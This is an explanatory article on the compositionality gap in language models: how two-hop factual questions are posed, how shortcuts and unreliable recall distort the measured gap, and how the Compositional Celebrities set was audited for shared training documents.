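# The compositionality gap in language models: what two-hop questions show about composition and shortcuts

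## What a two-hop question asks of a language model

A two-hop question is one whose answer depends on two facts in sequence, where the first identifies the subject of the second. An example is "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula. The song named in the question is the head entity. Stevie Wonder, who isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity, and Lula is the answer entity.

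Researchers put such questions to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) because a model may correctly name the song's singer, correctly name Stevie Wonder's mother, and still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this pattern in 2022, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts to test GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI models, as Khandelwal and Pavlick recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). Press and colleagues called the share of such failures the compositionality gap.

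The notation that goes with these questions is short. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The two facts above are then (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula), or in symbols (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃). A relation works as a function: it takes one entity and returns another, so r₁(e₁) = e₂ just means that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder. Putting the first fact inside the second gives

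r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

which one reads from the inside out. Take the song, find its singer, find the singer's mother. The bridge entity e₂ has dropped out of the formula, as it has from the question. Since a function returns a single value, the scheme only suits relations with one answer, or at least one best-known answer. "Mother" qualifies; "child" often would not.

### Where the facts sit, and what a written step changes

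The model receives only the question, with no supporting text, so it has to draw both facts from its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. In this literature, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it correctly answers the one-hop question about that fact.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. A small model might have 32 layers, while one of the larger models studied in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) has 80. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model produces one token, then repeats the whole pass to produce the next.

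Much of the factual recall seems to happen in the feed-forward layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes the computation as f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the list of numbers at one position, K holds stored patterns ("keys") and V holds a "value" for each key. The layer compares x with every key, f turns the match scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values. In a simplified example, a position representing Stevie Wonder matches a key, and the corresponding value points towards Lula.

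Two hops are harder than one because information moves through a model's layers in only one direction. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The model must first find the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then look up his spouse. If the fact about the performer is stored in layer 20 and the fact about the spouse in layer 10, the model identifies Lennon only after it has passed the layer where it could have looked up his spouse. A model could avoid this problem by storing the second fact in more than one place. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, offers some evidence for this, reporting results on model capacity consistent with models having to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly.

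Writing out the steps removes the difficulty. Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is", the bridge entity is part of its input. The next pass has the name available from the bottom layer, and only a one-hop question remains. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning means reaching the answer without them, so a test of it requires the model to reply "Yoko Ono" immediately. The two conditions test different things, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

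### Composition and the ways around it

For these questions, composition means using the bridge entity to reach the answer. A model can know both facts and answer correctly without using the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick make the same distinction between correct answers that come with a detectable internal trace of the intermediate result and those that seem to go straight from input to output.

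*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows a model using the bridge entity to produce its answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal representation of Texas, the bridge entity, and substituted that of California, the output became "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so both can contribute to a single correct answer.

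A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. Two kinds matter most, and both had been documented for single facts before anyone applied them to two-hop questions. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model filling the blank in "Barack Obama was born in ___". Chicago is the place that appears most often near Obama's name in the training text, so a model that relied on this subject-object association would ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". In a two-hop question, the same kind of association links the head and the answer. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together in writing about John Lennon, so a model may produce her name from the song title alone, without looking up who performed the song or whom he married.

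In the other shortcut, the model ignores the head entity and answers from the wording of the question. Elazar and colleagues call this pattern-object co-occurrence, but for two-hop questions it is usually called the relation-object shortcut. Suppose the question is which currency people use in the country where a certain Hollywood actor was born. "The US dollar" is a good guess whoever the actor is. A model that had learned nothing about actors would score well on a test set full of such questions.

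Biran and colleagues check for both shortcuts by deleting part of the question. If a model still answers Yoko Ono to "The spouse of Imagine is", it needed only the song title. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is", it needed only the wording. Neither prompt identifies John Lennon, so a correct answer to either is a reason to discard the question. The filter is sensible, but it might also discard questions that the model answers by composition, if the model happens to guess correctly on a shortened version.

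Elazar and colleagues estimated how much models rely on such associations, using existing training text and a statistical method that avoids retraining. They found this reliance in all 32 models they considered. Those were older fill-in-the-blank models answering one-hop questions, so the result makes shortcuts likely in two-hop questions but doesn't measure them there. Elazar and colleagues also grant that guessing from an association can be the right thing to do. If a model's training text never gave the birthplace of someone called Enrico Fermi, "Rome" is an educated guess, although such guesses spoil a test meant to detect something else.

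Some questions have fewer hops than their grammar suggests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" The bridge entity is nominally Andrew Johnson, but "17th US president" is so common a description of him that it practically works as his name, which leaves the model only one real lookup. Nobody has a sharp rule for when a description becomes that familiar, so any count of two-hop successes is somewhat vague.

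The distinction has practical consequences. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models could not combine facts without writing the steps down, people overseeing an AI system could put more trust in its written reasoning as a record of how it reached a decision. Yang and colleagues note that if a model stores "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" as a separate association, editing the underlying facts to correct the model will not update the combined one.

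### An earlier warning from reading tests

Designers of reading-comprehension tests had already faced this problem. These tests supply the text, so a system has to find facts instead of recalling them. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted a test that no system could pass by matching the question to a single sentence. They showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for questions that needed both, and collected about 113,000. One example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" They call Thom Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, the "bridge entity". In the standard version, the system receives the two paragraphs that the question came from and eight distractors, which a search picked for wording similar to the question's.

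Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, then built a model that could not do two hops across paragraphs even in principle. It used BERT, a language model from Google, to process the question together with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph it proposed an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer at all, and it kept the proposal from the paragraph where that score was lowest. Nothing passed from one paragraph to another. The model scored 67.08 F1, and the best system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.76. (The first figure is from the validation questions and the second from the hidden test set, so the comparison is close but not exact.)

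F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring, which follows *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test, ignores punctuation and articles and counts the words that the given answer and the correct answer have in common. Precision P is that count divided by the length of the given answer, recall R is the count divided by the length of the correct one, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "pygmy chimpanzee" and a system returns "chimpanzee", then P is 1, R is ½ and F1 is ⅔. The reported score is the average F1 over all questions, times 100. Partly correct answers raise this average, so it can exceed the percentage of exact matches. The original HotpotQA baseline, for example, had 59 F1 on the test set but only 45% exact matches.

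One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, and it gives the former name, so a reader can answer without reading about the reserve. When Min and colleagues cut the questions down to five words, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52 F1. On 200 bridge questions, people scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 F1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two that were supposed to be necessary.

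Min and colleagues then checked 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that 27 needed more than one hop. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained more description than a reader needed, 8 were simple one-hop questions, and the rest had faulty answers. Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of questions could be answered from one paragraph, based on their own sample of 100 questions of all types. The estimates probably differ partly because Min and colleagues took the distractors into account, insisting that whether a question needs several hops depends on both the question and the supplied evidence. But the 26 over-described questions and the 8 simple ones would be one-hop with any distractors, so the original check was also too generous.

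The one-paragraph model did little better than chance, however, on comparison questions that needed both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" When it had to search all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs, its score fell to about 38 F1, ten points behind the best system. Harder distractors lowered its score to 47 F1, but retraining on such distractors brought it back up to 60, which suggests that one round of changes is not enough to fix a test of this kind.

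When a language model answers a two-hop question from memory, its evidence is in effect all of its training text. No one chose the distractors in that text, and it is hard to check whether a single sentence already links the head entity to the answer.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, asked HotpotQA systems the sub-questions as well as the full question. One full question asked for the year in which Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system could correctly answer "1999" but name the wrong film when asked for it separately. Across 1,000 checked questions, the three systems got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the cases where they answered the full question correctly. Exact matching inflates these figures somewhat, but with the looser matching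 that Tang and colleagues also report, the range still works out at roughly 38% to 49%.

Their results also include the opposite case, where a system answers both parts correctly but gets the whole question wrong. This happened on only 3.0% to 4.9% of questions under exact matching. But it is common enough to need explaining in language models that answer from memory, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, still list it among the "puzzling failures" of current systems.

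A wrong answer to a two-hop question does not by itself show whether the model lacks one of the facts or fails to combine two facts it knows. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) labels a failure "Missing" if the model also gets at least one of the single facts wrong, and "Incorrect" if it gets every single fact right and only the combined question wrong. More knowledge might fix the first kind of failure, but it is much less clear what would fix the second. To distinguish the two, Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap over questions whose two facts the model knows.

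## How the gap is calculated, and what can distort it

Measuring the compositionality gap takes three questions per test item: one about the first fact, one about the second, and the two-hop question that combines them. The model answers each separately. The researcher discards every item on which the model got either single fact wrong, and the gap is the share of the remaining items on which it got the two-hop question wrong. If K is the number of items with both single facts right, and C is how many of those also have the two-hop question right, then

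gap = (K − C) / K

If a model gives both facts correctly for 200 questions but answers only 120 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 80 in 200, or 40%. This calculation uses Press and colleagues' definition, as Balesni and colleagues report it.

*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an item that counts towards the gap. The question is who was president in 2011 of the country where a certain Corona beer is made. The model correctly answered "Mexico" to the first sub-question and "Felipe Calderón" to the second, which named Mexico. But it answered the whole question with "Juan Manuel Santos", who was president of Colombia.

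*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 two-hop questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B got all 40 single facts right, but answered only 12 of the two-hop questions correctly in one wording and 14 in another, a gap of 40% or 30%. Google's Gemma-3-1B also knew all 40 facts and got 11 two-hop questions right in each wording, a gap of 45%. But it got only nine questions right in both wordings, so each wording had two correct answers that it missed in the other. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

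### The 2022 result on model size

Press and colleagues found that the gap didn't shrink as GPT-3 models got larger. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), this is because accuracy on single facts improved faster than accuracy on two-hop questions.

A larger model can be much better at two-hop questions without having a smaller gap. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 two-hop questions, a small model gets both underlying facts right for 200 questions and answers 120 of those 200 correctly. A larger model gets both facts right for 600 and answers 360 of those correctly. If neither model answers any other questions correctly, accuracy triples from 12% to 36%, but the gap is 40% for both. The share of questions with both facts right rises by 40 points and two-hop accuracy by only 24, which fits the pattern in the GPT-3 results.

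The survey concludes that the larger models recalled more facts but were no better at composing them. The ratio alone can't establish the second claim, because it is calculated on a different set of questions for each model. In the invented test, the larger model might correctly answer 160 of the original 200 questions and 200 of the 400 whose facts only it recalls. Its gap would then be 20% on the original 200, half the small model's, but still 40% overall. The additional facts are probably more obscure and harder to combine, which could produce this pattern. Comparing the models only on questions where both recall both facts would show whether this is happening.

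Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on experiments with LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Signs of the first hop, from the head entity to the bridge entity, grew stronger in larger models, but signs of the second hop did not. If GPT-3 behaved the same way, extra size would have helped with only the first hop. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap does shrink with size in some newer model families, so the 2022 result doesn't hold for all models.

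### Right answers from models that lack a fact

The two single-hop answers and the two-hop answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The gap uses only the two combinations in which both single-hop answers are right, but the other six are also informative. Jiang and colleagues counted all eight for two models that they had trained on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. UnifiedQA answered from memory, while RAG also read passages that the researchers had picked to usually contain the answers. The figures are percentages of all questions.

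| Single facts right | UnifiedQA, whole question right | UnifiedQA, whole question wrong | RAG, whole question right | RAG, whole question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 3 | 36 | 5 |
| Only the second | 13 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Only the first | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Neither | 2 | 37 | 3 | 14 |

The compositionality gap comes entirely from the top row. It is 15% for UnifiedQA and 12% for RAG.

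The row below it is odd because composition should fail without the first fact. When UnifiedQA got only the second fact right, it still answered the whole question correctly 46% of the time, and RAG did so 75% of the time. One question asked for the stadium of the team that won the 2006 NFC championship in American football. When asked only for the team, the model answered the Indianapolis Colts instead of the Seattle Seahawks. It still gave the Seahawks' stadium as the answer to the whole question, so it can hardly have used its answer about the team to find the stadium. Jiang and colleagues take such cases as evidence of shortcuts.

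Some of these cases could have explanations other than shortcuts. The model may know the first fact but fail the sub-question because of its wording, or it may pick a wrong bridge entity that happens to lead to the right answer, such as another author born in the same country. The test set also includes questions that don't require every intermediate answer. For example, a model can find which leader of France took office after 1979 without listing all the candidates. But the pattern is stronger on strictly two-hop questions, where the models succeeded 61% and 92% of the time when they got only the second fact right. RAG's figure is less surprising because the passages it retrieved usually contained the answer.

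UnifiedQA got at least one of the single facts wrong in nearly half of the whole questions it answered correctly. These questions don't affect the gap, which counts only questions where the model knows both facts. But a shortcut that works when the model lacks a fact presumably also works sometimes when it knows both and fails to combine them. The question is then counted as a success, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

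### Other quantities under the same name

Later papers often use the name, or a close variant of it, for a different calculation. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, take a plain difference in accuracy: the share of items with both steps right, minus the share with the whole question right. Items with everything right appear in both shares and cancel, which leaves

difference = (both steps right, whole wrong) − (a step wrong, whole right)

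The second term is a problem because it lets shortcuts offset failures. In the table above, UnifiedQA answers both sub-questions correctly for 21% of the two-hop questions, but it answers 34% of the two-hop questions themselves correctly. The plain difference is therefore −13 points, even though the model still gets the two-hop question wrong in 15% of the cases where it answers both sub-questions correctly.

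Alazraki and colleagues found a negative gap for people on their own questions, which mix common sense with arithmetic (for example, how many of the tools in a garage need a weatherproof cabinet if electrical items do). People got both steps right 78.9% of the time and the whole question right 82.8% of the time, which is possible because different people answered the steps and the whole. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions by Press and colleagues, language models averaged 53% on both steps and 52% on the whole question, a gap Alazraki and colleagues call negligible. But they also report only that "over 80%" of the failures involved a missing fact. If close to a fifth of the failures did not, the models failed on roughly 18% of the questions for which they knew both facts. The models wrote out their reasoning throughout, so none of these figures measures latent reasoning.

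*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) chains two school maths problems so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the chains. The "reasoning gap" is the model's actual accuracy on the chains minus this product.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides by all problems instead of only those whose steps the model can solve. Its "composition gap" is the share of problems where a model solves every intermediate step alone but fails the whole problem even when given the steps and their answers. For six models on 354 maths problems, the share was 33–48%. It dropped to 24–37% after the researchers removed problems that a language model had flagged as grading errors. A harsh or faulty grader inflates any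 measure of this kind. The share is also high partly because they selected problems that one particular model had failed as a whole despite solving the steps.

Even papers close to the original definition are sometimes unclear about the denominator. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap in their text as a "proportion of examples", which suggests all examples, but they plot it as a share of only those where the model gets each individual fact right. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) subtracts the accuracy that a logic program achieves by combining the model's partial answers, including wrong ones. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses "compositional gap" for low two-hop accuracy in models that have memorised the single facts, such as a small GPT-2 model with 93% accuracy on single facts and 1% on two-hop questions.

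The choice makes a large difference to the calculated gap. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 two-hop questions. It gets the first fact right for 80% of them, the second for 70%, and both for 600 questions. It answers 360 of those 600 two-hop questions correctly, and 60 of the other 400.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | 240 / 600 | 40% |
| Failures on known pairs, as a share of all questions | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |
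| Both facts right minus whole question right | 60% − 42% | 18 points |
| Shortfall from the expected product | 80% × 70% − 42% | 14 points |

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, count successes instead of failures. Their measure, latent composability, would be 60% in this example (100% minus the gap) if the model wrote no intermediate steps and none of the 600 questions was guessable.

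### How unreliable recall inflates the gap

The procedure treats a fact as known after one correct answer. But a model may recall a fact under one wording and miss it under another, and a two-hop question always words its facts somewhat differently from the sub-questions. Suppose a model recalls each fact 90% of the time and never fails to combine two facts it has recalled. To answer a two-hop question, it must recall both facts again, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its measured gap is therefore 19%, even though it makes no composition errors.

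Keeping only the items with both sub-questions right doesn't remove the problem in this example, because each recall is an independent draw. It would work for a model that always recalls 90% of the facts and never recalls the rest. That model also scores 90% on single facts, but the selection discards every item that uses a fact it can't recall, so the gap is zero. One correct answer per fact isn't enough to distinguish the two models.

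The product used by Hosseini and colleagues handles both. Each model should solve 81% of the two-hop questions and does, so the shortfall is zero. This assumes that the two parts of a question fail independently, which is plausible for unrelated maths problems but less so for facts about an obscure writer. A model that can't say who wrote a book probably can't give the writer's birth year either. When failures are correlated like this, the model knows both facts more often than the product implies, so the expected accuracy is too low and some failures of composition go uncounted.

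### How shortcuts shrink it

Shortcuts push the other way. Suppose that composition fails on some share f of the known pairs, and that a shortcut supplies the right answer anyway in 30% of those cases. The researcher sees only the remaining 70%. A measured gap of 40% then means

0.7 × f = 0.40, so f ≈ 0.57

With 600 known pairs, composition fails on about 343, shortcuts rescue 103, and 240 show up as failures. The true failure rate is 57%.

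The two distortions can occur together, and they needn't cancel out. If the same model also recalls each fact only 90% of the time, some of that 57% is failed recall. The model recalls both facts for 81% of all pairs and successfully composes 43% of all pairs, so it fails to combine about 47% of the pairs it recalls. The 90% and the 30% are invented, and finding the real values requires more than the measured gap. It takes separate tests of how consistently the model recalls the facts and how easily it can guess the answers.

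### Checking each fact several times

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a "double-gate protocol" to test how stable the model's knowledge of the facts is. They ask the model for each fact a question needs in four paraphrases, and the fact passes only if all four answers are right. Then they ask the sub-questions, as in the usual test. If a question passes both gates, they ask the model the full question. The share of these full questions that the model gets wrong is the "residual composition failure".

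The paraphrase gate removed 15–44% of the cases that the sub-questions alone would have let through (an appendix gives 14–48%), so a good part of what the usual test counts as known is not reliably known. The gate had a smaller effect on the failure rates, which were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher without it, depending on the model. But most of the questions in this benchmark need four or more facts, and models often failed well over half of those anyway, so the failure rates had limited room to rise.

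Three models had nearly the same share of stable facts, between 88% and 90%. On questions needing two facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12% and DeepHermes-3 47%. If knowledge alone determined the failure rates, they should have been similar.

However, these percentages come from very few questions, with 0 errors in 17, 3 in 25 and 9 in 19. The difference between the first model and the last is too big to be luck, but 0 in 17 and 3 in 25 could easily come from equally good models. In a larger test of short questions, with 360 cases per model, DeepHermes-3 failed 16.4% and Qwen2.5 10.8%, while Qwen3 again failed none. On a harder set, Qwen2.5 did worse than DeepHermes-3. The evidence that Qwen3 is better on short questions about dates looks strong, but the 47% figure looks unreliable.

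All the questions in the main benchmark are about the dates of historical events. The two-fact questions require the model to put two events in order, where the events are more than 50 years apart. These questions have no bridge entity, since the model can recall each date independently. They also have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would fail about half the time, close to DeepHermes-3's 47%. A model might also answer correctly from a rough sense of when the events happened, without knowing either date. The prompt also allowed up to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. The result is evidence that models with similar knowledge can differ in how well they use it, but it provides little evidence about latent reasoning through a bridge entity.

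Grading also adds some uncertainty. Yu and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade the answers. When a person regraded 225 of them, Gemini had accepted only 56.5% of the answers that the person considered right. In a separate review of 251 apparent failures, 70 were scoring or format errors. The reported failure rates are therefore upper bounds, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A strict grader also excludes facts that the model knows, which helps explain the small samples.

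Even a question that has passed the paraphrase gate may be answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on 122 such questions in three formats, and it got 26.2%, 19.7% and 15.6% right. Much of the drop came from the model declining to answer, which it did 3.3% of the time in the first format and 45.9% in the last. Only 24 questions received the same answer in all three formats.

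Yu and colleagues also tried to change the failure rate without changing what the model knows. They trained Qwen2.5 on questions needing two or four facts, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while the stability of its facts barely changed. But they trained on 120 questions, and the benchmark contains exactly 120 two-fact and four-fact questions, so the model may have been trained on the test questions. Six-fact questions are a fairer test because they weren't in the training. The failure rate on those fell less, from 78.9% to 59.5%, but this is still evidence that composition can improve while knowledge stays the same.

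The paraphrase gate does not control for shortcuts, and it might make them a bigger problem on ordinary two-hop questions. The facts a model recalls under every wording are probably about famous people and places, whose names are the most likely to appear next to the answer in its training text.

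## What the celebrity questions contain, and how many allow a shortcut

Press and colleagues first measured the gap on Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 two-hop questions generated from templates. Every question asks for a fact about the country or year in which a celebrity was born. One of them is "What is the capital of the birthplace of Nicki Minaj?" The bridge entity is Trinidad and Tobago, and the answer is Port of Spain. Another question asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Minaj was born. She was born in 1982, and the winner that year was Craig Stadler.

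In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues list the set's 17 categories. In 14 of them, the intermediate answer is a country. These categories have 468 questions each, 6,552 in total, and ask for the country's capital, latitude, longitude, telephone code, internet domain, standard country number, currency name, currency abbreviation, currency symbol, or name in one of five languages. In the other three, which have 2,141 questions altogether, the intermediate answer is a birth year, and the questions ask for that year's Masters champion, Nobel laureate in literature or US president.

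### One pattern, asked many times

The 8,693 questions are less varied than their number suggests. The head entity is always a person, the bridge is always a country or a year, and within a category only the name changes. The country categories also appear to reuse the same 468 people, so there is a question about the capital of the country where Nicki Minaj was born and thirteen others about its currency, its calling code and so on. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, count 117 countries among the bridge entities, an average of four people per country. If the people are the same throughout, the 6,552 country questions depend on 468 facts about where someone was born and at most 117 × 14 = 1,638 facts about countries.

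This limits the precision of any result from this set. Suppose a model gives all of these facts correctly when asked for each one separately, but gets 40% of the country questions wrong. If the 6,552 questions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 6,552), or about 1.2 percentage points. But if the model always got the 14 questions about a person all right or all wrong, there would be only 468 independent results, and the margin would be 4.4 points. If it did the same with all the questions about a country, there would be 117 results and a margin of 8.9 points. The real margin is probably somewhere between these extremes, since a model may get the capital right for Nicki Minaj and the calling code wrong.

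The overall figure also depends on the mix of categories. About 75% of the questions go through a country, and Yang and colleagues found, on a different set of questions, that models compose far better through countries than through years. For example, a model might succeed on 80% of the country questions whose facts it knows, but only 10% of the year questions whose facts it knows. If it knows the facts equally often in both groups, it would succeed on 63% overall. With equal numbers of country and year questions, the same model would score 45%.

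Reusing people also repeats mistakes in the answer key. The key gives Bruce Lee's birthplace as Hong Kong and Keanu Reeves's as Canada, but Lee was born in San Francisco and Reeves in Beirut. Each error presumably recurs in all 14 country categories. The errors do limited harm to the gap, because a model that gives Lee's correct birthplace is marked wrong on the first sub-question, and the item then drops out of the calculation.

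The word "birthplace" may be a bigger problem. The sub-question asks for the country of birth, but the full question doesn't specify the country. Asked for the latitude of the birthplace of Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, a model might use his birth city, Mogi das Cruzes, and answer −23, while the answer key gives −10, the latitude for Brazil as a whole. If the model's answers to both sub-questions match the key, the item counts as a failure of composition, even though the model only interpreted the full question differently (and arguably more sensibly). However, Press and colleagues included example questions in their prompts, which may have made the intended meaning clear.

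These are reasons for caution about the size of the gap, but one pattern of question is enough to show that models can know two facts and fail to combine them. The narrow design also lets a researcher keep the person the same, change the second fact, and check whether a model that can name the capital of Nicki Minaj's country of birth can also name its currency. If the model knows both facts about Trinidad and Tobago but answers only the question about the capital correctly, it can't have failed the other because it didn't know where she was born.

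But the set can't be used to measure the gap for two-hop questions in general. It has no songs, books or companies as head entities and no people as bridges, so it has nothing like the question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". And because each category has only one wording, we can't use it to distinguish a failure to compose from trouble with that wording. Zhang and colleagues describe two-hop failures as unstable across domains and settings, so there is little reason to expect a gap measured on birthplaces to hold for authors.

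Models also fail on questions that follow other patterns. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap on tasks that include arithmetic and translation. The 20 questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* start from things such as films, buildings and paintings. Besides the two models described earlier, the researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. It gave 39 of the 40 single facts correctly but answered only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly in one wording and 11 in another. Twenty questions are too few to give a precise rate, but these results make it unlikely that the gap is specific to celebrity birthplaces.

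### The search for shared documents

Press and colleagues meant to combine facts that a model was unlikely to have seen together. Many pages give Nicki Minaj's birth date, and many name the winner of the 1982 Masters, but few writers have a reason to connect the two. Yang and colleagues object that nobody had checked this assumption against training text. They searched Dolma v1.5, a public corpus for training language models, for documents that mention both the head entity and the answer entity, and found at least one for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%).

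| Bridge | The question asks for | Questions | Share with a common document | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Capital | 468 | 100% | 0 |
| Country | Latitude, rounded | 468 | 100% | 0 |
| Country | Longitude, rounded | 468 | 100% | 0 |
| Country | Internet domain | 468 | 98.7% | 6 |
| Country | Calling code | 468 | 97.4% | 12 |
| Country | Name in Spanish | 468 | 97.2% | 13 |
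| Country | Numeric country code | 468 | 94.2% | 27 |
| Country | Currency abbreviation | 468 | 93.4% | 31 |
| Country | Currency name | 468 | 88.5% | 54 |
| Country | Currency symbol | 468 | 76.3% | 111 |
| Country | Name in Russian | 468 | 75.0% | 117 |
| Country | Name in Japanese | 468 | 71.6% | 133 |
| Country | Name in Estonian | 468 | 64.3% | 167 |
| Country | Name in Urdu | 468 | 20.5% | 372 |
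| Year | US president | 708 | 98.4% | 11 |
| Year | Nobel laureate in literature | 708 | 87.6% | 88 |
| Year | Masters champion | 725 | 81.2% | 136 |

The last column adds up to 1,278, which is also 8,693 minus 7,415. The paper's total is 1,728, evidently because two digits were swapped.

Removing every question with a shared document would leave an odd test of 1,278 questions. Of these, 802 (63%) ask for a country's name in another language, including 372 that ask for it in Urdu, and none ask about a capital. The rate of shared documents is low for Urdu, probably because Dolma is mostly English text. A model trained mainly on English may not know the Urdu names, in which case those questions would not count toward the gap either.

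### From a shared document to a shortcut

A single shared document is weak evidence that a model could have learned an association. For example, the latitude of Mozart's birthplace is 47, and any full list of his works contains that number because the standard catalogue numbers them from 1 into the hundreds. Such a list counts towards the 100% for latitudes, but it is unlikely to teach a model to answer 47 when asked for the latitude of Mozart's birthplace. Two-digit numbers appear in almost any long text, so the perfect scores for latitude and longitude may reflect how common those numbers are more than any association with the celebrities.

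The worry is much more serious with capitals. Emma Watson was born in Paris, John von Neumann in Budapest and Björk in Reykjavik, and all three are in the set. The answer to each of their two-hop questions is also their city of birth, a single fact found in any biography. A model that ignored the word "capital" and named that city would be right. When choosing facts for their own test set, Yang and colleagues exclude cases like this, where another well-known relation links the head directly to the answer. The audit of Compositional Celebrities makes no such distinction and counts Watson and Paris the same way as Mozart and 47.

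Searching whole documents also probably overestimates how many existing questions are contaminated. Models train on stretches of text of limited length, so a celebrity on the first page of a long document may never appear in the same stretch as an answer on the last page. Overestimating is the right way to err when building a clean test set, since it means removing any question that might be contaminated.

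The audit misses some shortcuts too. Yang and colleagues note that they didn't search for every alternative name, used only one corpus, and left out guesses based on the wording of the question. Such guesses would often be right in the currency category, where the euro is the answer for several countries. A model can also often name the right president without knowing the exact birth year. Ronald Reagan was in office from January 1981 to January 1989, so a model needs only a rough idea of Scarlett Johansson's age to name the president in the year she was born. Similarly, Seve Ballesteros won the Masters in both 1980 and 1983, so a model that confuses those two birth years can still name the right golfer.

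GPT-3 was not trained on Dolma. Yang and colleagues used Dolma because the training data of most widely used models is inaccessible. Pairs that are common in one large collection of web text are probably common in another, so Björk and Reykjavik surely appeared together in GPT-3's training data. But when a pair occurs in only one Dolma document, the audit is weak evidence about whether it appeared in GPT-3's training data.

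The audit didn't test whether models actually use the associations. The most relevant evidence in the same paper is a comparison on other questions. Yang and colleagues built two sets with nearly the same mix of question types, but filtered only one against shortcuts. Latent composability was about three times lower on the filtered set, which was also scored more strictly. Shortcuts therefore likely inflate scores on Compositional Celebrities as well, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, since both the questions and the scoring differed.

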